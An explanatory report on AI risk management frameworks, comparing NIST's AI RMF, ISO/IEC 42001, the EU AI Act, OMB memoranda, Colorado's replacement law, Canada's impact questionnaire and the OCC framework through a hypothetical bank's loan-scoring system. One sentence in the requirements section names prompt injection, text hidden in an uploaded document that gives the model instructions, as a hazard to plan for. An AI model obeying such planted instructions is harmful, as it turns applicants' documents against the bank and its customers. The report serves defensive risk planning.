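# Risk management frameworks for AI deployment: testing, traceability and accountability requirements

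## What an AI risk management framework is and whom it binds

An AI risk management framework is a structured set of steps and responsibilities for finding, measuring, reducing and tracking the risks of AI systems. A few of these frameworks are laws enforced by fines. Most are guides, standards or instructions from a government to its own agencies. The steps are much the same in each: an organisation works out whom a system could hurt, tests it before release, keeps records, puts named people in charge and watches what happens afterwards. The frameworks differ mainly in who has to follow them and the consequences of not doing so.

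In a hypothetical example with illustrative figures, a bank buys a language-model system from a software company. The system reads 40,000 small-loan applications a year, scores each applicant's creditworthiness and drafts a decision, which a loan officer signs or changes. A later version approves small loans by itself, which makes it an agent, an AI system that takes actions through tools or other software instead of only producing text or scores. The software company is the provider, the organisation that develops an AI system (or has it developed) and supplies it under its own name. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. Because the bank lends in the European Union and in the United States, including Colorado, several sets of rules apply to it.

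Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Suppose the system wrongly recommends refusing 2% of applicants, or 800 people a year, and there is a one-in-200 chance each year that an attacker steals all 40,000 files. On average, the theft affects 200 people a year, a quarter as many as the wrong refusals. Few risk managers would rank the theft lower for that reason alone, because it would affect everyone at once and the bank could not take the files back, whereas a refused applicant can often try another lender. Multiplying likelihood by severity gives a first ranking, but someone still has to judge what kind of harm each risk involves.

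A control is any technical or organisational measure that prevents, detects or corrects a failure, and the loan officer is one. If officers catch three in four of the wrong refusals, 600 applicants get their loan and 200 do not. Those 200 are the residual risk, the risk that remains after the controls are in place, and someone at the bank has to decide whether it is acceptable. The figure depends on the assumed catch rate. It also does not cover the later version of the system, where no officer checks an approval before the money goes out and a wrong approval can leave a borrower with a debt they cannot repay.

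### The four functions of the NIST framework

The best-known voluntary framework comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement and standards agency. NIST published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023. More than 240 organisations contributed over 18 months, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the framework's "Core" into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage, which together contain 72 numbered outcomes. NIST says the outcomes are not a checklist and need not be worked through in order, though it expects most users to set up govern first and then start on map.

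Govern covers the organisation more than any single system. The bank would list the laws that apply to it, alongside, in the United States, the federal regulators' guidance on model risk and the framework used by examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. It would keep an inventory of its AI systems, write down who does what, and have its executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk. It would also plan for failures of the provider's service. At 40,000 applications a year, roughly 160 arrive each working day, so the bank could return to reading them by hand only if it still employed people who can do that.

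Under the map function, the bank describes the system and its setting. It records the intended purpose (for example, small loans to individuals but not mortgages), the limits of the system's knowledge, how people will use and oversee its output, and the consequences of errors. It then estimates the likelihood and magnitude of each impact. NIST lists evidence to use, including past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and feedback from people outside the team. The bank should then know enough to make an initial decision on whether to proceed.

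In Measure, the bank tests those estimates before deployment and regularly afterwards, in conditions close to real use. Some of the assessors should be people who did not build the system. The outcomes cover accuracy, safety, security, privacy and fairness, as well as a way for affected people to report problems and appeal. Another outcome, easily overlooked, is that the organisation documents the risks it will not or cannot measure. This is especially important for the bank because it learns whether a borrower repays only if it made the loan, so its records do not show how many of the people it refused would have paid. The 2% rate of wrong refusals in this example is invented, and a real bank would struggle to measure it.

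In the Manage function, the bank uses the findings to decide how to respond. NIST says a high-priority risk can be mitigated, transferred, avoided or accepted. The bank could add an officer's review, shift some of the cost to the provider by contract, keep certain applications out of the system, or accept the errors. It would document the residual risk and assign people to switch the system off if it strays from its intended use. It would also track incidents and tell those affected. NIST defines negative residual risk as "the sum of all unmitigated risks". Read literally, that would exclude what remains of a risk after a control has partly reduced it, as with the 200 applicants above.

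None of the 72 outcomes contains a number. Under map, the organisation determines its own risk tolerance, and under measure it demonstrates that residual safety risk does not exceed that tolerance. A bank that treated wrong refusals the same way and set its tolerance at 800 a year could do without the loan officer and still be within its limit. The framework is meant for hospitals, software firms and banks alike, so it can hardly set one acceptable error rate. An outsider who learns that a bank follows the NIST framework therefore learns a good deal about its procedures but very little about how many people it wrongly turns away.

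### The revision, and a version 2.0 that does not exist

Version 1.0 is still the current text. NIST states that it "is being revised", but as of November 2026 the agency had not announced a replacement. Several websites have nevertheless reported one. AI Security Wire's *NIST Publishes AI RMF 2.0 with New Guidance on Adversarial Machine Learning* describes new content on supply-chain security and incident response. Readers should treat any requirement attributed to "AI RMF 2.0" in a vendor's brochure or a draft policy as unfounded until NIST publishes such a text.

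The revision is partly political. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, as the agency's *Executive Summary* (2023) page now notes. Version 1.0 has a whole category on workforce diversity, equity and inclusion under govern, which will presumably be removed or heavily rewritten. The separate outcome on evaluating fairness and bias matters more to a lender. NIST could keep it without using the terms it was told to remove. It is unclear whether NIST will do so, but US law against discrimination in lending binds the bank either way.

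NIST also extends the framework through "profiles", which adapt it to a technology or a sector. The profile for generative AI, published in July 2024, is relevant to the bank because the bank's system runs on a language model. In April 2026, *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) proposed another profile for critical infrastructure, which in the United States includes financial services as well as power and water. The profile would address needs that the general framework covers only briefly: deterministic behaviour (the same input always gives the same output), resistance to deliberate attack, and systems that degrade gracefully and fail safely. It would also help operators give developers and suppliers requirements they can act on. The examples include agents that respond to cyberattacks autonomously within tested guardrails, and diagnostic assistants with an "AI bill of materials", an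 inventory of a system's components. So far there is only a plan and a request for input, so operators have nothing new to comply with.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump issued Executive Order 14434, which directs US federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the order uses the existing statutory definition of AI and does not change earlier laws, regulations or contracts. Both terms therefore cover the same systems for now.

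### A certifiable standard, a law and an order to agencies

Organisations cannot be certified against the NIST framework, but they can be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, which the two main international standards bodies published in December 2023. It is a management-system standard, structured like the older ones for quality and information security. It requires the organisation to set an AI policy, assess and treat its risks, assess the impact of its systems on people, audit itself, have senior management review the results and correct what went wrong. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation must state which it applies and justify leaving out the rest. An outside certification body then audits the organisation against these requirements and returns for regular checks.

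The auditor certifies how the organisation runs its AI work. If the bank's provider shows a 42001 certificate, the bank learns that the provider has a process for finding and fixing errors, but not how often the loan system is wrong. The certificate also does not establish compliance with the EU AI Act.

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is a law that sorts AI by use. It bans a short list of practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and those bans have applied since February 2025. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, and disclosure duties for uses such as chatbots and synthetic media. The heaviest continuing duties apply to high-risk uses, where errors can seriously affect people's rights, safety or access to services. Some of these involve AI inside products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. The others are on a list of sensitive uses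 that includes assessing individuals' creditworthiness, so the bank's system is high-risk.

Most of the high-risk duties fall on the provider. It must manage risk throughout the system's life, control the quality of its data, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and show that the system conforms to the Act before selling it. The deployer has fewer duties, which include following the instructions for use and assigning competent people to oversee the system. A deployer can also become a provider. If the bank used a general-purpose chatbot that was not designed for lending to score applicants, it would become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the provider's duties. The Act also applies to companies outside the EU when people in the EU use their systems' output.

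The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were to begin in August 2026, but this year's amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then generally come under the duties only if their design later changes significantly. A version of the bank's system that drafts decisions might therefore stay exempt for years, but an upgrade that lets it approve loans by itself could well count as a significant change.

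Breaking the high-risk duties can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A bank with a turnover of €2 billion, for example, could be fined up to €60 million. For the banned practices, the limits are €35 million and 7%.

In the US federal government the nearest counterpart is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It binds federal agencies in their own use of AI and nobody else, so the bank falls outside it. A federal agency that used the same system to decide on loans would fall inside, because the memorandum treats AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on, among other things, access to credit. For every high-impact use the agency must carry out seven minimum practices:

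- test the system before deployment;
- complete an AI impact assessment, a written analysis made before use of whom the system could affect, how, and what the agency will do about it;
- monitor performance and possible harms while the system runs;
- train the people who operate it and check that they are competent;
- provide human oversight, intervention and accountability suited to a high-impact use;
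- offer remedies or appeals to people whom its decisions affect;
- consult end users and the public, and make use of what they say.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put these practices in place, and compliance records would show whether they did. An agency that cannot comply must stop using the system. However, the agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing, on the grounds that following it would increase risk overall or impede critical operations.

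### What became of Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which older guides often present as the first comprehensive AI law in the United States, will never take effect. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, weeks before the original was due to start on 30 June (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The old act would have required deployers of high-risk systems to run a risk management programme, with the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as benchmarks for whether it was reasonable, which would have given two voluntary documents legal weight. The new act drops the duty to conduct impact assessments and many other procedural obligations, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

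The remaining duties are mostly about informing people. The new law covers automated technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision about a consumer, and a drafted loan decision looks like a clear case. Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* (2026) lists the main duties: documenting intended uses, notifying consumers beforehand and explaining adverse outcomes within 30 days. The same security vendor puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation. Consumers can also correct wrong personal data and, in some cases, have a human reconsider the decision. Holland & Knight (2026) report special accommodations for creditors, so the bank would need to check how much of this applies to it. It should also reread its contract with the provider, because the law voids clauses that indemnify a party for its own discriminatory use of the technology,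 which limits what "transferring" a risk can achieve.

The start date is 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) cautions that a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it. The state's Department of Law kept that date in the interim draft rules it published in October 2026.

| Instrument | Who must follow it | Force | From when | Penalty |
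|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF 1.0 | Nobody; any organisation may | Voluntary guide | January 2023 | None |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that want the certificate | Voluntary standard, sometimes a contract term | December 2023 | Loss of the certificate |
| EU AI Act, listed high-risk uses (credit scoring among them) | Providers and deployers | Law | 2 December 2027 | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
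| EU AI Act, high-risk AI in regulated products | Providers and deployers | Law | 2 August 2028 | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| M-25-21, minimum practices | US federal agencies | Order within government | 3 April 2026 | No fine; the agency must stop the use |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developers and deployers of covered technology | State law | 1 January 2027, unless a court delays it | Up to $20,000 per violation |

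### Voluntary or binding

Supporters of voluntary frameworks point to how varied AI is and how much it changes. NIST wanted a framework that organisations of any size and sector could adapt to their circumstances, and that could itself change as AI develops. A statute is much harder to adjust. The current US administration takes a similar position. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

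Crenshaw (2026) wrote *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* to Colorado's regulators for the US Chamber of Commerce. He objects that parts of the draft go beyond the statute, require things that companies cannot operationally do, and differ needlessly from other federal and state frameworks. He also notes that the state has published no quantitative estimate of compliance costs, and asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations.

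Supporters of binding rules focus on the people affected by AI decisions. A loan applicant did not choose the bank's system and usually cannot inspect it, and a voluntary framework gives her no recourse if the bank ignores it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, argues that even Colorado's new law does too little to protect people in her position. EPIC objects that the law exempts many of the industries most likely to automate such decisions, and that only the attorney general can enforce it, so people cannot sue a company that violates their rights. In October 2026, EPIC joined the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy organisation, in asking the state for stronger rules.

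Both sides can find support in the past two years. The EU postponed its high-risk duties by more than a year, and Colorado dropped its impact assessments before anyone had to write one. To the Chamber's side, this suggests that legislators wrote detailed duties before organisations could meet them. The same events are equally good evidence that duties without a firm date tend to be delayed or dropped, which is what advocates of binding rules fear. The two sides disagree less than they appear to about the value of binding commitments. Colorado's attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust, and Crenshaw replies that such a policy statement does not bind future enforcement and gives businesses nothing concrete to plan against. An applicant could raise the same objection to a bank's promise to follow the NIST framework.

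## Setting purpose, risk level and requirements before building or buying

Outsiders can more easily check a bank's promise to manage risk once the bank has written down what its loan system is for and what the system must never do. The best time to do this is before the bank signs a contract. At that stage it can fix a missing log by adding a line to the specification, whereas a year later it would have to dispute the omission with a supplier it has already paid. The usual order is to enter the use in an inventory, set its limits, classify the risk, assess the impact on people and turn each risk into a requirement.

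### The inventory and the limits of use

An AI inventory lists uses, so the same software can appear in it several times. If the bank's language model also answers staff questions about annual leave, that use gets a separate entry with much lower stakes. Memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Executive Office of the President, 2025), requires US federal agencies to update their inventories at least once a year and post a public version. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt. The bank has no such duty to publish, but it still needs an inventory because it can't classify uses it hasn't recorded.

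AI inventories fail mostly because they miss uses. A loan officer who pastes an application into a chatbot through a personal account has created a new and probably serious AI use, but whoever keeps the inventory won't see a purchase order or approval for it. Network records will reveal some of these uses, and asking staff without threatening to punish them will probably reveal more.

Each entry then needs limits on the system's use. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may document what a system is and is not designed to do, who may start it, which data it may reach, what actions it may take and when a person must review or suspend it. The entry for the first version of the loan system might permit it to score individuals who ask for up to €5,000 and to draft a decision. It might forbid the system to handle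 mortgages, use social media data or access the payment system. The bank should enforce as many of these limits as it can through access rights, because software without credentials for the payment system cannot send money, whatever its instructions.

The later version needs its own entry. M-25-21 defines a "significant modification" as a change that alters the AI's impact enough to make earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. Giving the AI permission to release money clearly meets that definition, even if the underlying model is unchanged.

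### Classifying by a list of uses: the EU AI Act

An AI system's risk classification determines how much work its deployment requires. The EU AI Act identifies high-risk systems mainly through Annex III, which covers eight areas, such as employment, law enforcement and access to essential services. Only the uses named within each area count as high-risk. Leaseurope's *When is Artificial Intelligence High Risk?* (2025) notes that these include AI intended to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score, with an exception for detecting financial fraud.

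The Commission was supposed to publish guidelines on the list by 2 February 2026. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) appeared on 19 May, and the text was still a draft when the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) reviewed it that summer. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but they do show how the Commission reads it. DLA Piper (2026) reports that the draft distinguishes between assessing someone's creditworthiness, meaning their ability and willingness to pay, and producing a credit score, the number that represents it. The bank's system does both, and either would be enough to make it high-risk.

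Article 6(3) of the Act lets a provider exempt a listed system that poses no significant risk. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
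- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment on the list.

Both versions of the bank's system are high-risk, even though the drafting tool might seem to qualify for the exemption as preparatory. The exemption is never available to a system that profiles people, and EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects such as someone's economic situation. It is hard to see how a system could score an individual's credit without doing that.

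The provider also cannot make the product exempt by splitting it into modules. It might sell one module that extracts income from payslips, another that ranks applicants and a third that writes the letter. The European Commission would assess them as a single system if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual, and it applies the same reasoning to agents that carry out linked actions. A tool that only sorts incoming documents into folders could still be exempt if it is genuinely separable and does not affect how anyone examines the case.

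A system's risk level depends largely on its intended purpose, which the provider sets through its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. If a provider markets a general assistant for every kind of office work and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes them. For example, forbidding credit scoring in the terms of service is not enough if the sales examples show it.

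A list is predictable, but its boundaries can be odd. A system that assesses only companies falls outside the credit entry. Assessing an owner who personally backs a company loan also falls outside it, because the draft treats the company as the main beneficiary of the credit, even though the owner may owe the bank as much as a consumer would. Freelance designers and journalists count as natural persons, yet in one of the draft's examples, a system that scores the owner of an unincorporated business is outside the entry as long as it uses only business data. A bank that lends to sole traders would therefore have to know exactly which data fields its system uses.

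### Classifying by a score: Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Under Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, federal departments complete a questionnaire of a little over a hundred questions about the project, the system, the data and the people affected, first during design and again before launch. The answers to the risk questions add up to a raw impact score. The answers to the mitigation questions, on matters such as consultation, data quality, privacy and procedural fairness, add up to a separate mitigation score.

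If the mitigation score is below 80% of its maximum, the raw score stands. If it is 80% or more, the department deducts 15% from the raw score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum possible score, sets the level:

| Score | Level | Expected impact |
|---|---|---|
| 0–25% | I | Little or none, reversible and brief |
| 26–50% | II | Moderate, probably reversible, short-term |
| 51–75% | III | High, difficult to reverse, ongoing |
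| 76–100% | IV | Very high, irreversible, perpetual |

The directive does not bind a private bank, but the bank can still apply its method to the system. Suppose the drafting version has a raw score of 48%, which puts it at Level II, and the version that approves loans by itself reaches 56%, or Level III, because it scores higher on the questions about replacing human judgement. At Levels III and IV a person must make the final decision, so a Canadian department could not run the second version as designed.

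If the department also earns 80% of the mitigation points, its score falls to 0.85 × 56%, or 47.6%. That is Level II, where a system may decide without direct human involvement. With 79%, it would get no deduction. A single sharp threshold like this gives people a strong reason to look for the last few points wherever they are easiest to earn. Because all the mitigation answers count toward one total, the department could earn the deduction mostly through consultation and privacy work while having nothing that stops a wrong payment.

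The tool can still distinguish the two versions, which the EU list cannot. It also makes the department answer specific questions. The Canadian government expects departments to publish the results, so a researcher who thinks an answer is wrong can at least point to it.

### Classifying by consequences and autonomy: the OCC framework

On 4 November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued a framework for its bank examiners through the bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026), whose title follows the federal renaming of AI. The framework concerns generative AI and agents most directly, because the regulators' 2026 model risk principles cover other AI models.

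The OCC suggests that classification may rest on the potential consequences, the transfer of agency (how far the system acts in place of people) and the degree of human oversight, rather than on technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents. M-25-21, by contrast, excludes software whose behaviour is defined only by human-written rules, so a federal agency could use a simple set of rules to pay out loans without triggering any of the memorandum's duties.

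The framework has sixteen components, which the OCC groups under six pillars:

- purpose, the actions the system may take;
- risk, the consequences if its output or action is not fit for purpose;
- control, the measures that may prevent unauthorised, inappropriate or unsafe actions;
- oversight, the people who monitor the system and are accountable for its use;
- resilience, the bank's ability to detect, contain and recover from a failure while critical work continues;
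- assurance, the evidence that the controls keep working.

They come with an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers. Morrison Foerster list factors a bank could consider in its own classification, including reversibility, financial impact, autonomy, the sensitivity of the data and the scope of the system's permissions. The two versions of the loan system use the same data and affect the same applicants, but they differ in autonomy and permissions. They also differ partly in reversibility, since an officer can discard a bad draft but cannot easily recover money that a borrower has spent. The version that approves loans would therefore belong in a higher tier than the one that drafts decisions. The drafting version would still belong well above an internal writing assistant, because a wrong refusal is serious.

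None of this is an enforceable requirement. Banks are not expected to assess themselves against the document, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). They will probably still read it closely, because it contains the questions their examiners may ask. The earlier model risk guidance, SR 11-7, is a precedent. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, judged it to be a rule despite its label, according to an American Banker opinion article, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*.

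### Whether human review should lower the class

The three methods give different answers for the same bank (the Canadian scores are illustrative):

| Method | Version that drafts decisions | Version that approves small loans |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk | High-risk |
| Canada's questionnaire | 48%, Level II | 56%, Level III, or Level II after the deduction |
| OCC factors | Lower tier, because an officer decides | Higher tier, because the system commits money |

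Most of the difference comes from how each method treats the loan officer. In the EU, credit scoring is on the high-risk list whether or not an officer is involved. The Commission reasons that human oversight is one of the duties imposed on high-risk systems, so it cannot also exempt a system from those duties. Human involvement can help show that a task is merely procedural or preparatory, but a provider cannot declare a system low-risk just by adding a reviewer. The OCC allows oversight to count directly in setting the risk level.

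The case for the EU position is strongest when budgets are tight. Suppose the bank classifies the drafting version by its residual risk, the illustrative 200 wrong refusals a year, and puts it in a low tier with few duties. If the bank cuts the number of officers a year later, which the low tier allows, many of the errors that officers used to catch will get through, but the classification will still assume the original number of officers.

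On the other hand, if the classification doesn't account for the officer, a system that drafts letters gets the same class as one that sends money. The bank's testers and auditors have limited time, and treating every system alike can leave too little of it for the most dangerous use. A sensible compromise is to classify each system twice, once without any controls to decide which duties apply, and once with them to decide where to focus first. The bank would then have to repeat the second classification whenever it changed the number of officers or what they check.

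### Impact assessments

An impact assessment examines how a high-risk system may affect people. Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, from private organisations that provide public services, and from any deployer that uses high-risk AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. High-risk systems in critical infrastructure are exempt. A private bank that uses high-risk AI for credit scoring is therefore responsible for the assessment, not the company that supplies the software. The duty starts in December 2027, along with the other duties for listed uses.

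The bank must complete the assessment before first use, and it must describe:

- the process in which it will use the system;
- how long and how often it will use it;
- the categories of people likely to be affected;
- the specific risks of harm to them, taking into account the provider's information;
- how human oversight will work;
- what it will do if the harm happens, including who handles complaints.

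For the loan system, "applicants" would be too broad a category. Young adults and recent immigrants often have short credit histories, so the system has less data to assess and may refuse them more often. People who are paid in cash have few payslips to upload. A bank that identifies these groups before paying for the system can ask the provider how many such cases it tested, if any.

The bank then notifies the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for the Act, of the results. It must update the assessment when the facts change. It may rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case or on one the provider has made. Reusing an assessment saves work, but it encourages banks to copy assessments, and a provider does not know who applies to a particular bank.

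M-25-21 requires more than Article 27 in some respects. Federal agencies' assessments must compare the expected benefits with existing processes, examine whether the data suits the purpose, estimate costs and schedule reassessments. A reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the system must look for gaps. The reviewer's comments go to the person who accepts the risk, who must sign. Article 27 does not require an independent reviewer or a signature accepting the risk. The bank could usefully adopt both, because an analysis that nobody has to accept can describe a serious harm in detail without changing anything.

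### From a hazard to a requirement

The assessment is useful only if its findings reach the people who build and buy the system. A common way to share them is a requirements table in which each row links one hazard to the person responsible for it.

Suppose the later version approves 10,000 small loans a year by itself. In one case in 500 it reads an applicant's yearly income as monthly income, so 20 people a year get a loan sized for someone who earns twelve times as much. "The system shall be accurate" would not help, since nobody could say whether a given product meets it. The bank needs a statement that a specific product could fail:

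| Column | Entry for the misread income |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The system overstates income and approves a loan the borrower cannot repay |
| Requirement | The bank releases no money unless a second source confirms the income figure |
| Control | A separate program compares the figure with salary payments into the applicant's account and sends any mismatch above 10% to an officer |
| Test | Staff run 500 old applications with planted income errors and count how many reach payment |
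| Log field | Both income figures, their sources, the result of the comparison and the model version |
| Owner | The head of consumer lending, who can suspend automatic approvals |

The control is a program that compares two numbers. It is used instead of a second language model because, although it can also fail, it is unlikely to misread a payslip in the same way as the model it is checking. The pass mark for the test has to be set before anyone sees the result.

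Writing out the row also shows how much extra work and delay it would cause. If one applicant in ten has no salary payments to compare, 1,000 applications a year that would otherwise be approved automatically go to an officer, about four each working day. Many of those applicants will be self-employed or paid in cash, and they will wait longer for an answer than salaried people. This delay is a new hazard that needs its own row, perhaps with a limit on waiting times.

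The table covers only the hazards someone thought of. A team that has never heard of prompt injection, in which text hidden in an uploaded document gives instructions to the model, will not write a row for it. The team will probably produce a better list if it includes a loan officer, a security specialist and someone who handles complaints. Public reports of incidents at other lenders also help.

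### Turning requirements into purchase terms

A bank that builds its own system can give the table to its engineers, but this bank is buying, so it must turn each column that depends on the provider into a contract term. For the control, the service must pause between the system's approval and the payment. For the test, the bank must have the right to run its own cases before acceptance and after each new version. For the log field, the service must return the income figure and its source document, and the bank must be able to keep those records when the contract ends. The owner must get advance notice of changes to the model, because the next update could otherwise invalidate the test results without the bank knowing.

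Federal guidance already sets out many such terms for agencies. M-25-21 recommends that agencies keep sufficient rights to their data, avoid dependence on a single vendor, document the system's known limits and test purchased AI in real-world conditions. Its companion, M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, turns this approach into acquisition rules and has applied to new solicitations since autumn 2025. Under M-25-22, agency contracts bar vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without explicit consent. The contracts must also cover data and model portability, ongoing performance monitoring and notice before a vendor adds new AI features. For high-impact uses, the vendor's terms must let the agency carry out the minimum practices in M-25-21.

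Testing is harder when the buyer cannot see inside the product. M-25-21 lets an agency then query the service and observe the outputs, or give the vendor evaluation data and receive the results. It also tells agencies to make sure vendors do not train their systems on the test data. Test cases are much less useful for the next version once the vendor has them, because the vendor may train on them. The bank would do better to run the 500 altered applications itself and keep some back for later tests.

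The bank is not a federal agency, so it cannot insist on M-25-22, but it can benefit indirectly. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, that companies will have to develop products that follow the government's rules to compete for its contracts. A provider that already offers these terms to an agency will find it harder to say they are impossible. A small bank dealing with a very large provider may still get a standard contract and no negotiation. If the contract lacks a term needed to control a serious hazard, such as the pause before payment, the bank should buy something else or leave automatic approval switched off.

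### When organisations classify themselves

A weakness of all the methods so far is that the organisation classifying a use saves money if it assigns a low risk class. In the EU, the provider makes the assessment under the supervision of the market surveillance authorities. A Canadian department fills in its own questionnaire. US agencies decide whether AI is a "principal basis" for a decision, and an agency whose officers sign every letter can argue that the officers, not the AI, are the principal basis. M-25-21 limits this argument by allowing a high-impact finding whether or not a person oversees the decision. It also presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including decisions on requests for federal loans, and an official who disagrees must tell the agency's chief AI officer in writing.

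The current memorandum has a single high-impact class, which leaves less room for argument than the Biden administration's rules, which separated AI that affected safety from AI that affected rights. Anex-Ries told IAPP that agencies will probably find this significantly easier because they make only one determination. Pilots remain a gap. A programme of limited scale and duration is exempt from the minimum practices if the chief AI officer certifies it, although the agency must still apply them where practicable and let people opt out when possible. The memorandum sets no numerical limit on scale or duration, so an agency could avoid the practices for years by repeatedly extending a pilot.

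Defenders of self-classification say that the organisation knows its system best and that regulators could never examine every use in advance. They are probably right, which is why most proposed remedies make a wrong classification easier to discover afterwards. Public inventories let journalists and researchers compare agencies and notice when one moves a use out of the high-impact class, as some did in 2026. They can also dispute an agency's reasons if those are published. US agencies must release a summary of each waiver, and of each determination that a use presumed to be high-impact is not, with the justification, as far as law and policy allow.

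The EU has a similar check. A provider that relies on Article 6(3) must document its reasoning and register the exempted system in an EU database. The Commission proposed dropping that registration in its 2025 package of amendments. According to Paul, Weiss, the Parliament and the member states' governments kept a simplified form of it after the EU's data protection bodies objected to the proposal. Keeping it was sensible because registration is a small burden for an honest provider, and without it a regulator would have no list of the systems that providers had exempted.

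Outside review would go further, but it is not routine under any of these arrangements. The independent reviewer under M-25-21 works for the same agency as the person seeking approval for the system, and may depend on that agency for promotion. OCC examiners come from outside the bank, but their findings about individual banks are generally confidential, and the bank's inventory is private too. An applicant refused by a US bank would usually have no way to learn which tier the bank had chosen for the system that assessed her, or why.

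## Testing before release

The bank can test the system against the requirements table before any applicant depends on it. The main frameworks all call for such tests, but they leave the acceptable error rate to the organisation. Once the bank has chosen a rate, it can use simple arithmetic to work out how many test cases it needs, which is often more than people expect.

### What the rules require

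Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to test them before selling them or putting them into service. Under the current wording, on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, providers must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. A metric is what the testers measure, such as the share of applicants whose income the system misreads. The threshold is the value at which the system fails the test. A probabilistic threshold makes sense because no provider can guarantee that a language model will never misread a payslip.

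Setting metrics and thresholds before testing stops the provider from choosing them to fit the results. A provider that measured errors in ten ways could probably find one that made its product look good. The choice of metric also determines whose losses count. If a bank measured only the share of loans that go unpaid, a system that refused nearly everyone would pass easily. The bank therefore needs one metric for wrong approvals and another for wrong refusals, with a threshold for each.

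The Act gives no figures for the thresholds, so the provider sets them and must judge whether the residual risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. Article 9 covers only risks that better design, development or technical information can reasonably reduce. The provider's tests will not reveal whether the bank employs too few loan officers to read the drafts properly.

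US federal agencies have a looser duty. Memorandum M-25-21 requires them to develop pre-deployment tests and risk mitigation plans that reflect expected real-world outcomes, and to identify the expected benefits, but it does not require them to set a pass mark before testing. The measure function of the NIST framework calls for tests in realistic conditions, a record of the test sets and tools, and an account of how far the results apply in other conditions.

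NIST also calls for measures of uncertainty alongside test results. A report of "no errors in 300 cases" is incomplete without one, because a system that makes a serious error in one case out of 100 would still produce that result about one time in 20.

### Validation in banks

Banks have tested their credit models for decades as part of validation, which means producing evidence that a system is fit for its intended use, ideally through people who did not build it. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* divides validation into conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. Most of this work comes after release.

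The validators check conceptual soundness by examining the design, its assumptions, the choice of data and the developers' own tests. For the loan system, they might ask whether it takes income from the payslip or estimates it from the job title. They might also discover that well-written cover letters raise the score. Writing quality is doubtful evidence that an applicant will repay, and rewarding it could disadvantage people writing in a second language.

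For outcomes analysis, the validators compare the system's output with what happened. The bank could take 5,000 loans it made three years ago, remove the repayment records and have the system estimate each borrower's chance of default. Among borrowers given a 5% estimate, about one in 20 should have defaulted. If one in eight did, the system underestimates that group's risk, even if it ranks borrowers in the right order.

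Someone then has to be able to act on the findings. The regulators use the term "effective challenge" for critical analysis by experts who have the relevant knowledge, enough independence to stay objective and enough standing to get changes made. A junior analyst who finds a serious flaw but cannot delay the launch lacks that standing.

Validation generally comes before a model's first use. The guidance allows exceptions for reasons such as an urgent business need, and suggests limiting the model's use or watching it more closely until validation is complete. The bank might, for example, cap automatic approvals at 20 a day until then.

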